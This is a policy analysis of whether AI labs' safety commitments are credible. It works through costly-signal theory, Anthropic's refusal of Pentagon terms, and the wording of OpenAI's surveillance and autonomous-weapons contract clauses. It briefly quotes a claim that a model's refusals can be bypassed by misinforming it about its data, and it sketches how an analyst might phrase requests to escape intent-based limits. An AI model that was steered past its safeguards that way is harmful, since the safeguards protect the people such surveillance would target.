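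The employer learns something from education only because it is a greater burden for one of the two groups than for the other. If the burden were the same, everyone would make the same choice. Likewise, an expensive safety measure is a sign of sincerity only if it is a worse deal for a lab that does not care about safety than for one that does.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied these ideas to AI in October 2023. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* was written for policymakers who need to judge what governments and companies intend. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down, and describes four kinds:

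- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this when they announced red lines.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that a lab accepts from the start, such as the cost of building facilities to test its models.
- **Installment costs** come later, such as the cost of continuing to verify how a system behaves.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the lab can recover some of the money depending on what it does afterwards. CSET's examples include investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

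The report's case study of private companies favored Anthropic over OpenAI. It credited Anthropic with making its safety commitment more credible by holding back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, which meant giving up possible revenue.

An insincere party may also make sacrifices to win trust. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It argues that sunk costs would do little to reassure them, because an aggressive state would gain even more from being trusted than a restrained one. It would therefore make the same sacrifices and wait for a chance to act aggressively. An AI lab has far less at stake, but the same reasoning applies if an insincere lab expects a reputation for safety to bring in enough business to justify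 the sacrifice.

### A worked example

Suppose a customer threatens to cancel a contract worth 200 with a lab unless the lab drops a limit on how the customer may use its model. All the numbers here are invented. Outsiders don't know how much the lab values keeping the limit. They think any value from 0 to 300 is equally likely, so their best guess is 150.

Any lab can announce the limit without giving anything up, so an announcement gives outsiders no reason to change their guess of 150 for how much the lab values the limit. If walking away means losing the contract, only a lab that values the limit at more than 200 will walk away. Outsiders who see a lab do so can raise their guess to 250, the midpoint between 200 and 300.

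Now suppose the lab also expects its refusal to attract new customers worth 150. Refusing then costs it only 50 overall, so a lab that values the limit at just over 50 will refuse. The refusal looks the same from outside, but outsiders should raise their guess of how much the lab values the limit only to 175. Refusing is also less risky for a lab that thinks the customer may be bluffing.

| What the lab expects if it refuses | It refuses if it values the limit at more than | Average value among labs that refuse | Average value among labs that give in |
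|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of 200 | 200 | 250 | 100 |
| Even chance of losing 200 or losing nothing | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Certain loss of 200, new customers worth 150 | 50 | 175 | 25 |

The last column shows that outsiders learn more from a lab giving in when it had less to lose by refusing. A lab that drops a limit to keep a contract worth 200 may still care a good deal about the limit, but if it drops the limit when refusing would have cost only 50, it cannot care much.

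The test is what the lab expected when it decided. An unexpected rush of new customers afterward doesn't make its refusal less sincere. The example also doesn't show why a lab values its limit. It might do so on principle or because it fears losing staff.

### What Anthropic's refusal cost, and what it gained

Anthropic had reason to expect serious harm when it refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, because Hegseth had named the possible penalties two days earlier. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that when the company sued in March, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Pentagon work alone accounted for hundreds of millions of that.

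Anthropic also described specific losses. One partner had switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, ending more than $100 million in expected revenue. Talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions had run into trouble, and one financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract.

These were Anthropic's own estimates, and it had a reason to stress the damage because it was asking the court to stop the designation. Other parties have provided some support. A federal appeals court thought Anthropic would likely "suffer some irreparable harm" but declined to pause the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

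*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public also warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on safety. The warning is weak evidence of actual losses, because companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

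Claude's US downloads rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day, when it reached first place in Apple's US App Store. Its revenue from in-app purchases rose 28% and then another 25% over the same two days. On 28 February, almost four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT as on the day before. These figures come from the app analytics company Sensor Tower, as reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026).

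The dispute was only one reason for Claude's rise. The app ranked 124th on 28 January, and 9to5Mac reported that it entered the top 10 on 13 February, after a Super Bowl campaign that mocked ads in ChatGPT. But by Lee's figures it was back outside the top 20 on 22 February, so the dispute probably explains much of the final jump.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic benefited from its refusal. Most of its revenue came from business customers, so app downloads are a poor guide. According to Particle News, its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed a confidential draft of its share offering. That growth makes it hard to argue that the refusal crippled the company, but demand for AI was growing rapidly anyway, and Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute.

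How much the refusal shows about Anthropic's sincerity depends on what the company expected on 26 February. It could probably foresee some public sympathy, since Amodei had been making his case in public for weeks. It could also have hoped that the Pentagon was bluffing or that a court would step in. But it could hardly have counted on reaching first place in the App Store, and the threat to its government business was explicit. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders cared about the two limits, for whatever reason, and were willing to risk a lot of money to keep them, but it isn't evidence that the limits would have worked.

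OpenAI also suffered a loss, but some users left because it signed the contract, not because it kept any limit in it. OpenAI made a clearer sacrifice for safety in August, when it paused some work on its models over safety concerns, while Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom. Freedman considered the effort legitimate, but also thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If so, the pause was a smaller sacrifice than it seemed, just as new customers made up for some of what Anthropic lost through its refusal.

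### What a rival's accusation is worth

A rival lab knows the technology and sometimes has inside information, but it also gains if people believe its accusations, whether or not they are true. An accusation is therefore evidence only to the extent that the rival would be more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard is weak. A rival would call it weak 90% of the time if it were weak and 80% of the time if it were sound, so the rival's accusation should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 53%. An independent expert might call it weak 60% of the time if it were weak and 10% of the time if it were sound, so the same accusation from the expert should raise the estimate from 50% to about 86%.

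A rival's accusation can still be useful if others can verify it. Competitors have a strong incentive to find real flaws, and their motive doesn't matter much once others can check what they found. For example, anyone could confirm that xAI's Grok 4 documentation was missing, but outsiders had no similar way to check Amodei's charge that Altman was lying.

Accusations are also more believable when they hurt the accuser. In the "safety theater" memo, Amodei criticized OpenAI's safeguards, writing that getting around a model's refusals was often "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing", The Decoder reported. That criticism applies to Claude too, so Amodei had less reason to invent it than to invent a flaw unique to OpenAI.

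People with no stake in either company are usually better witnesses. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes this point about a different accusation, that AI companies warn of catastrophe to promote their products. Alexander's evidence includes surveys of researchers who mostly have no company ties, and warnings that Amodei gave in 2013, before working in the industry. It also includes people who put money at risk to speak, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked losing $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024.

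However, people who leave a lab are not always neutral. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, publicly attacked its priorities when he resigned in May 2024, and joined Anthropic within the month (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Helen Toner, a co-author of CSET's report, was on OpenAI's board when the report praised Anthropic, and helped to remove Altman as chief executive the following month. These histories don't make their criticisms wrong, but they make it notable that Toner called OpenAI's pause in August 2026 a positive sign, since a grudge against Altman would have inclined her to criticize it.

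Outsiders also cannot assume that former employees who stay quiet are satisfied. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' equity if they criticized the company.

### Six tests for a safety commitment

The six questions below apply to any lab's limit on military use. The first four concern whether the limit can prevent harm, which is the issue in an accusation of safety theater. The last two concern whether outsiders have good reason to believe the lab. Combining the answers into a score would be a mistake because a single failure can make a limit useless.

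1. **Is the forbidden use defined?** If a contract bans "mass surveillance" without saying what that is, the lab and the customer can sign it with different things in mind. Nobody can show that a vague promise has been broken, so making one risks little. But a precise definition may leave out the important case. For example, a ban on tracking named individuals is precise, and it would still allow the analysis of everyone's movements in a city.

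2. **Does the limit add anything to existing law?** If the law already forbids a use, a lab gives up nothing by forbidding it as well, and an insincere lab would do the same. Still, repeating the law in a contract may be worthwhile, since it can give the lab its own right to act if the government breaks the law. A limit that goes beyond the law may also be empty if the customer never wanted to do the forbidden thing.

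3. **Can the lab see a breach?** Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude, so it depended largely on the Pentagon to follow the rules. Access to a customer's prompts would help, but a lab can collect records that nobody reads, or read them without learning what the customer did with the answers. A lab that reports no breaches may just not have been able to detect any.

4. **Can the lab stop a breach?** It might do so by making the model refuse, by cutting off access or by ending the contract. Having the power to do this is different from being willing to use it, especially against a large customer. This test also counts in a lab's favor exactly what the Pentagon objected to, a supplier's ability to interrupt military work. A high mark here does not mean that the arrangement is a good one overall.

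5. **Can an outsider check?** Published contract text, court findings and independent audits all help. Proving that something is *not* happening is much harder. Patell and Guest point out that a country would need to know both that the AI systems it can see are harmless and that there are no others. Similarly, a clean audit of one military system reveals nothing about a system that the auditors don't know exists. Labs can also do well by publishing a lot about things that matter little. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), for example, looks for public reports of safety evaluations, which show that a lab disclosed its tests but not that its safeguards work. And some secrecy is legitimate in classified work, so failing this test is not proof of bad faith.

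6. **Has the lab paid to keep the limit?** This is the hardest test to fake, but the cost may be smaller than it looks if refusing also brings in customers or keeps employees from leaving. A lab that has never had to choose between a limit and a contract has not failed the test. It simply hasn't taken it. The meaning of a sacrifice can also change over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) asks how signals shift in meaning when there are perverse incentives, and after Claude's success in the App Store, the next lab to refuse a military contract may have marketing in mind. Finally, past sacrifices are an imperfect guide to future ones. Patell and Guest warn that leaders and their aims can change, and that a cost which seems large today may look small beside what a party could later gain by breaking its word.

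## Does OpenAI's contract forbid mass surveillance of Americans?

The contract language that OpenAI published on 28 February did little more than require the Pentagon to obey surveillance law, which allows much of what most people would call mass surveillance. The language it announced on 2 March goes further and appears to stop an analyst from deliberately monitoring Americans with purchased data, but it leaves room for monitoring that the government can describe as a by-product of something else. Both judgments are based on a few sentences, because neither side has published the whole contract.

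The phrase "mass domestic surveillance" comes from OpenAI's list of red lines and appears in neither set of published contract clauses. On 28 February, OpenAI said the contract made explicit that such surveillance was not a lawful use, but the clauses it quoted on the same page don't include that statement. It may be in the unpublished part of the contract.

### What the February text allowed

The February text begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Any lawful use is therefore allowed unless another sentence prohibits it. Two sentences deal with intelligence and monitoring.

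The first covers intelligence activities. It requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, Executive Order 12333, and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The Pentagon already has to follow these rules, so repeating them forbids nothing new, though it may give OpenAI grounds to complain if the Pentagon breaks them.

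The second sentence looks more like a ban. It rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Each part of it is weaker than it first appears:

- **"Unconstrained monitoring."** The published text does not define "unconstrained". As Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* pointed out, almost any constraint might be enough to take monitoring outside the ban. A search limited to one city or one month has a constraint.
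- **"Private information."** The text does not say whether this includes records that anyone can buy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) concluded that the wording left location, web browsing and financial data from brokers "up for grabs".
- **"As consistent with these authorities."** This could mean that the ban exists alongside the listed laws, or that it applies only as far as those laws already do. On the second reading it adds nothing to them.

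Another sentence bars domestic law enforcement, but again makes an exception for whatever the law allows. It cites the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws.

These clauses do little to support OpenAI's claim that later changes in the law could not loosen the limits. The published text gives a date for the Pentagon's weapons directive but not for Executive Order 12333, which a president can rewrite without Congress. If the contract holds surveillance to the rules as of a particular date, it must do so in a passage that OpenAI has not quoted.

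*OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying* (The Atlantic, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, as saying that the original language appeared "to essentially be saying 'all lawful use.'" Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, described the contract the same way. This agreement between a critic and the government is fairly strong evidence that the original language set no separate limit on surveillance.

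### What surveillance law permits

How much protection the February text gave therefore depends on the laws it names.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that it required the government to get a warrant to obtain a person's phone-location history from a phone company. The Pentagon has nevertheless bought similar data without one. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant, according to Transformer. The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, confirmed in 2024 that it bought browsing data.

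A possible defense of these purchases is that the 2018 case concerned records a company had to hand over, whereas data brokers sell theirs willingly. But as Laperruque (2026), who works on surveillance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, explained in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, the executive branch has never published its full reasoning, and no independent court has ruled on the purchases. On data purchases, then, a contract that refers to the Fourth Amendment in effect refers to a legal opinion that outsiders cannot read.

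OpenAI's contract cites the **Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act** (FISA) of 1978 as a safeguard. The law governs electronic spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States. Section 702, added later, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their conversations with Americans. Under Section 215, also a later addition, the government collected Americans' phone records nationwide for about a decade.

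**Executive Order 12333** sets rules for intelligence work that FISA does not cover. Laperruque lists several programs that gathered data on millions of people under the order, and says military and intelligence agencies rely on it to buy large commercial datasets. The contract also cites the National Security Act of 1947, which set up much of the modern intelligence system and is not a general ban on domestic surveillance either.

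These rules predate AI models. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) examines how rules designed for databases should apply to AI models, which work differently. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence first explained how the requirements of Executive Order 12333 apply to such models only in November 2024, in guidance it called interim.

#### Incidental collection

The government often acquires Americans' data while targeting someone else, which intelligence lawyers call incidental collection. An agency may know that a dataset contains Americans' data and still consider its collection incidental because that data is secondary to the agency's purpose.

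US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if only 1% of those users were American, the military would have acquired location records on nearly a million Americans while, by its own account, targeting none of them.

The government has long argued that "surveillance" means collecting information, not searching information it already holds. On that view, an official who looks up an American by name in a database of intercepted messages is not conducting surveillance. AI makes such searches far more powerful, as Amodei had warned. Scott, who directs surveillance oversight at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has asked Congress to close the gaps for both purchased and incidentally collected data before it renews Section 702, and treats AI analysis as the reason for urgency.

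### What the March amendment added

The 2 March amendment has two sentences. The first begins with "Consistent with applicable laws" and forbids the Pentagon from letting the system be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

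The amendment is a real improvement on the February text. It names purchased data, which the earlier text did not, and covers the use of such data as well as its purchase, making it harder to argue that analyzing records already in hand is exempt. It also omits the February qualifier "unconstrained", so on its face it protects even a single American from targeted monitoring. Independent lawyers told The Atlantic that the new language seemed meaningfully different and at least implied limits beyond existing law.

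The same lawyers thought it could still permit a good deal of surveillance. They were mostly concerned about the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". EFF, a digital rights group, noted that the government has insisted for years that its mass surveillance of Americans happens only incidentally, meaning not intentionally. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) compares OpenAI's "intentionally" to the word "wittingly", as used by James Clapper in March 2013, when he was director of national intelligence. A senator asked him whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered no, and then "Not wittingly." Documents leaked by Edward Snowden a few months later showed that the NSA routinely did.

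The contract could have used a stricter standard, such as one covering surveillance that the Pentagon knew would happen or recklessly allowed. Because the contract uses the word "intentionally", OpenAI has to show what the user was trying to do, and the user's reasons may be classified.

OpenAI did not give The Atlantic definitions of "tracking", "surveillance" or any other term in the clause. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said that the legal meaning of "surveillance" leaves out the activities that worry people most. He doubted that the Pentagon would apply the term to building dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Anthropic partly funds Carson's political group, but The Atlantic's other experts had similar worries.

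"Personal or identifiable information" may not cover records with the names removed, even if a model could easily work out whose they are. In surveillance law, "U.S. persons" normally means citizens and permanent residents, so the clause may not protect many immigrants. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" raises the same problem as the similar phrase in February, since a government lawyer could read the whole sentence as banning only surveillance that is already illegal.

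That last reading seems strained to me. It would make the second sentence, on purchased data, almost pointless, since the Pentagon believes buying such data is legal. Courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect and prefer a specific ban to a general permission such as "all lawful purposes". But outsiders have not seen the other clauses, and one of them could change the result.

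OpenAI said the amendment makes explicit that its tools "will not be used to conduct domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". That summary leaves out the clause's word "intentionally", which lawyers objected to most. Whatever the reason for the omission, it is a small example of safety-washing, because the summary describes a stronger restriction than the clause contains.

### The phrase Anthropic would not delete

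Anthropic had tried to handle purchased data differently. According to Amodei's memo, which The Decoder quoted, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to delete the phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data" from its terms.

Amodei had a stake in the dispute, but other accounts support much of his. According to Transformer, people briefed on the negotiations told the New York Times that Emil Michael asked Anthropic on the afternoon of 27 February to allow the collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans, such as location and browsing records. Anthropic wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on such data. Michael asked for Amodei, who was in a meeting, and Hegseth declared the talks over shortly afterward.

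Michael confirmed the subject of the disagreement two days later, while calling Amodei a liar. He said Anthropic wanted to stop the Pentagon from using "any *PUBLIC* database", and that this would have hurt military readiness. The concern is serious, because a badly drafted ban on bulk data could prevent an analyst from using a shipping register. Government task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind if it neglected openly available information about adversaries, according to The Spokesman-Review. Without seeing the draft, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's phrase was that broad or covered only data about Americans.

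Michael's wording also shows how the Pentagon might read OpenAI's February text. If the Pentagon regards data from brokers as "public", it is unlikely to treat the same data as "private information".

Anthropic's position was not stricter than OpenAI's in every respect. Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, which includes Americans' communications gathered incidentally. OpenAI said in March that its agreement did not cover the NSA at all. Anthropic objected to Claude's use on data the government buys without a judge's involvement, but accepted its use on FISA material, which is subject to at least some court supervision.

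The Pentagon refused Anthropic's phrase on a Friday and accepted OpenAI's clause on purchased data by the following Monday. One explanation is that OpenAI's clause restricts the Pentagon less, because it depends on what the user intends, while Anthropic's phrase depended on what data the user analyzes. Another is that the Pentagon had come to see refusing as riskier. It had just expelled the supplier it was using, and Axios reported that the agreement with OpenAI seemed to be in jeopardy after a public backlash. The Pentagon's acceptance of the clause therefore does not prove that the clause places no real limit on surveillance.

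### A list of protesters

Suppose a Pentagon analyst has phone-location records that the department bought from a broker. The records show where each device went but not who owned it. The analyst asks the model to combine them with public social media posts and list the people who attended protests in one city. The model finds devices that were near the protests, traces where they were overnight, and matches them with people who posted from the same streets at the same times.

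**Under the February text**, the Pentagon could probably justify this if its lawyers considered it lawful. They could argue that purchased records and public posts are not "private information", and that a search confined to one city is not "unconstrained". The requirement for a foreign intelligence purpose would be a bigger obstacle, because attending a protest is not foreign intelligence. But the analyst might say the aim was to find foreign organizers, and a unit protecting troops in the city might say it was not conducting an intelligence activity at all.

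The strongest obstacle may be the Privacy Act of 1974, which isn't mentioned in the published text. The Act generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, although it has exceptions, including one for authorized law enforcement. If the list broke that law, it would not be a "lawful purpose". But the Pentagon's own lawyers would be the first to decide whether it did. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, told The Atlantic that in such disputes the government typically acts first and litigates afterward.

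**Under the March text**, the request looks forbidden. The analyst wants to use commercially acquired data to identify protesters, most of them Americans, and that is hard to call incidental. A lawyer could still argue that making a single list is not "tracking" or "monitoring", which suggest watching someone over time, or that the records were not "identifiable" until the model matched them. Both arguments seem weak because the analyst is asking for a list of names.

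The analyst would do better to ask the model for devices that were at the protests and had also visited a foreign embassy. The stated target would then be foreign agents, but the model would still have to process the movements of thousands of American protesters, and the results may include Americans who went to the embassy for a visa. The Pentagon could call all of that incidental, and the March text does not clearly forbid it.

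**Under Anthropic's limit**, as Amodei and the press describe it, both requests would break the contract whatever the analyst's purpose, because the records are commercial data on Americans acquired in bulk. Without the disputed phrase, the answer is less certain, because the Pentagon could argue that a list from one city is not "mass" surveillance. That may help explain why Anthropic refused to delete the phrase.

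| | February text | March text | Anthropic's limit, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers purchased data? | Only if it is "private information" | Yes, if "personal or identifiable" | Yes, if acquired in bulk |
| Depends on the user's purpose? | Partly | Yes | No |
| List of protesters | Probably allowed if otherwise lawful | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| Search for foreign agents among protesters | Probably allowed if otherwise lawful | Unclear | Forbidden |

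The table compares only what the words forbid, not whether either lab could detect such a request.

### How OpenAI and the Pentagon replied

OpenAI's first replies were poor. When asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon obtain or analyze commercially available data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress the opposite five years earlier, and a declassified 2022 intelligence report described purchases of such data.

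Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that the Pentagon had not asked the company to support analysis of bulk data on Americans and that the agreement did not permit it. When asked where the agreement said so, Barak could not point to a clause and replied that both sides' lawyers shared this interpretation. Mulligan told Transformer that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying data, but that a ban on mass domestic surveillance was a "binding condition of use". Mulligan did not respond when asked where the contract contained the ban.

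A shared interpretation has some value, since the parties' intentions can matter in court. But an unwritten interpretation is hard to prove, and the officials who share it can be replaced. OpenAI properly addressed the objection only by negotiating the March language.

*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post written from inside the company, argued that critics were putting too much weight on the contract's wording. It said that the "true test of this deal is not the contract language" but the safeguards OpenAI would build and its ability to monitor use. The post proposed tracking the use of AI for mass analysis of people's data as a risk, in the same way as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and warned that it was too soon to "declare victory". This is more modest than OpenAI's official position on 28 February, when the company said it was "confident" that mass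 surveillance of Americans "cannot happen".

OpenAI's remedy for a violation is to end the contract, and vague wording makes a violation harder to show, although no wording can stop a customer who is determined to misread it. Engineers also need to know what the contract forbids when they decide what the safety stack should block.

The Pentagon mainly replied that it had never wanted to spy on Americans. An official told Axios the amendment showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Lewin said the government intended to honor the contract as written and that using AI for mass domestic surveillance had "never been an object". These assurances may be sincere, but they do little to settle the matter. The Pentagon has not said whether it counts the analysis of purchased data as mass surveillance, and its argument with Anthropic suggests that it does not.

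### When the amendment was signed, and who can read the contract

OpenAI signed the agreement for classified networks on 27 February. On 2 March, it announced the amendment as language that the two sides had added, but people familiar with the deal told Axios at the time that nobody had formally signed it. No signing date has become public since. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the company's restrictions, including the one on mass domestic surveillance, were "reflected in our signed agreement". The amendment is therefore likely to be in force, although Evans did not mention it specifically.

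The full contract is still secret. Mulligan at first promised a fuller explanation of its terms, then told a questioner on 3 March, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's national security division, told The Intercept that selling a contract to the public without letting the public read it was "not sustainable". He saw two possibilities. OpenAI might know that its red lines were "fake" and want cover, or it might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. A third possibility is that both understand the contract as OpenAI says they do, which publishing it would help to show.

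The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of documents about the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an OpenAI contract document dated 27 February with a section headed "System Oversight". The government had blacked out everything under that heading. The parties therefore wrote something about oversight, but the released text doesn't show whether it helps OpenAI detect surveillance.

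The release also showed how hard it is to establish which text is in force. One document described models for the Pentagon with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely decline a request. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said that it was not final and that the correct document would follow. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon supplied the full final contract. The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, but the conflicting statements about the document came from the government's lawyer.

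### The exclusion of the NSA

When OpenAI announced the amendment, it said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. Mulligan said this also covered the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Fortune (2026). If the exclusion holds, it may protect Americans more than the disputed adjectives do, because two of these agencies are known to buy Americans' data.

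But the contract language OpenAI quoted does not include the exclusion. OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed it, and Carson doubted that it was in the contract. OpenAI's website says that serving these agencies would take "a new agreement", while Altman wrote that it would take "a follow-on modification to our contract", which sounds easier.

Mulligan had earlier described a different limit, telling an OpenAI colleague that the contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50 of US law, as Fortune (2026) reported. Title 50 covers most of the NSA's work, while Title 10 governs the armed forces. Excluding Title 50 work would not necessarily exclude the DIA, which can also work under Title 10, so excluding agencies by name is clearer.

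Excluding intelligence agencies still leaves gaps. Laperruque asks what would happen in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, and whether an excluded agency could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a request for it. Other parts of the military also buy data. Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app records, is a combatant command, and the February contract document allows OpenAI's engineers to work with combatant commands.

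Poulson found that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. The contract doesn't contradict the announcement, because Cyber Command conducts military operations in computer networks and is not an intelligence agency. But Cyber Command is close to the NSA, and Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, led both at the same time.

OpenAI never presented the exclusion as permanent. Mulligan wrote in March, "I would want to work with NSA if the right safeguards were in place," without specifying the safeguards. The NSA has been keen to use the labs' models. It had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, but parts of the agency lost that access in June amid the supply chain dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all"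 AI models. The NSA is central to the government's voluntary program for testing new models, but the official did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

Letting the NSA test a model is different from supplying one for intelligence work, so OpenAI could join the program without abandoning the exclusion. OpenAI has no publicly known agreement to serve the NSA or the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies. A classified one could exist, and OpenAI has not publicly promised to announce it.

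## Does OpenAI's contract forbid autonomous weapons and automated decisions?

The published part of OpenAI's contract does not forbid autonomous weapons. Its ban on letting the model direct them on its own applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each strike. The clause on automated decisions is limited in the same way. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms on 2 March, but the amendment it published did not change these clauses.

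### The red lines and the clauses

OpenAI's red line on weapons is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no exceptions, but the contract has two. It bars the Pentagon only from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons", and only in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

If a person helps direct the weapon, the Pentagon could argue that the model is not acting "independently". The published text doesn't specify how much the person must do. If no law, regulation or policy requires human control of a particular weapon, the model may direct it alone, because the contract allows "all lawful purposes" that it does not prohibit.

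The next sentence of the contract requires rigorous testing before deployment for "any use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". It may only restate Pentagon policy on AI in general. But if the contract kept OpenAI's model out of such weapons, there would be little reason to mention how the Pentagon must test them.

OpenAI's red line on automated decisions is also broader than the clause in its contract. The red line rules out using the technology for "high-stakes automated decisions", such as "social credit" systems, which score people on their behavior. The clause stops the model from taking over only those decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same laws and policies.

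If the Pentagon wanted the model to decide which contractors' employees may enter a base, the clause would forbid it only if a rule reserved that decision for an official. The published text doesn't name any decisions that need human approval, so anyone applying the clause would have to check the rules case by case. The clause might not cover a social credit system at all, because the model would only produce a score and an official would formally make the decision. The March amendment on surveillance may protect Americans better, since such a system would need to monitor them.

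The clauses would still give OpenAI grounds to end the contract if the Pentagon broke its own policy on human control, but they add little or nothing to the rules that already bind the Pentagon. OpenAI said it was confident that its models could not power autonomous weapons, citing the contract language, its safety stack, its cloud-only deployment, and existing law and policy. But when it answered Anthropic's concern about fully autonomous weapons, it argued only that such weapons need a model running on the device, which its cloud-only deal does not allow.

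### What Directive 3000.09 requires

How much the weapons clause forbids depends mostly on DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous if it meets this definition. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

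An officer who sends a missile against a particular formation of enemy tanks on the screen is using a semi-autonomous weapon, because the formation is a specific group. If the officer instead sets the missile to find and destroy any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how the Pentagon intends to use it, as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the Pentagon fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they could operate fully autonomously. Only doctrine and policy require a human to choose their targets.

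#### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that both kinds of weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had kept the phrase from the 2012 version instead of clarifying it.

The rule does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding to launch a weapon and setting where and for how long it may search for targets, then let it select which ones to strike. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

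The Pentagon has described the policy as stricter than its text. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as a system that needs no operator after activation.

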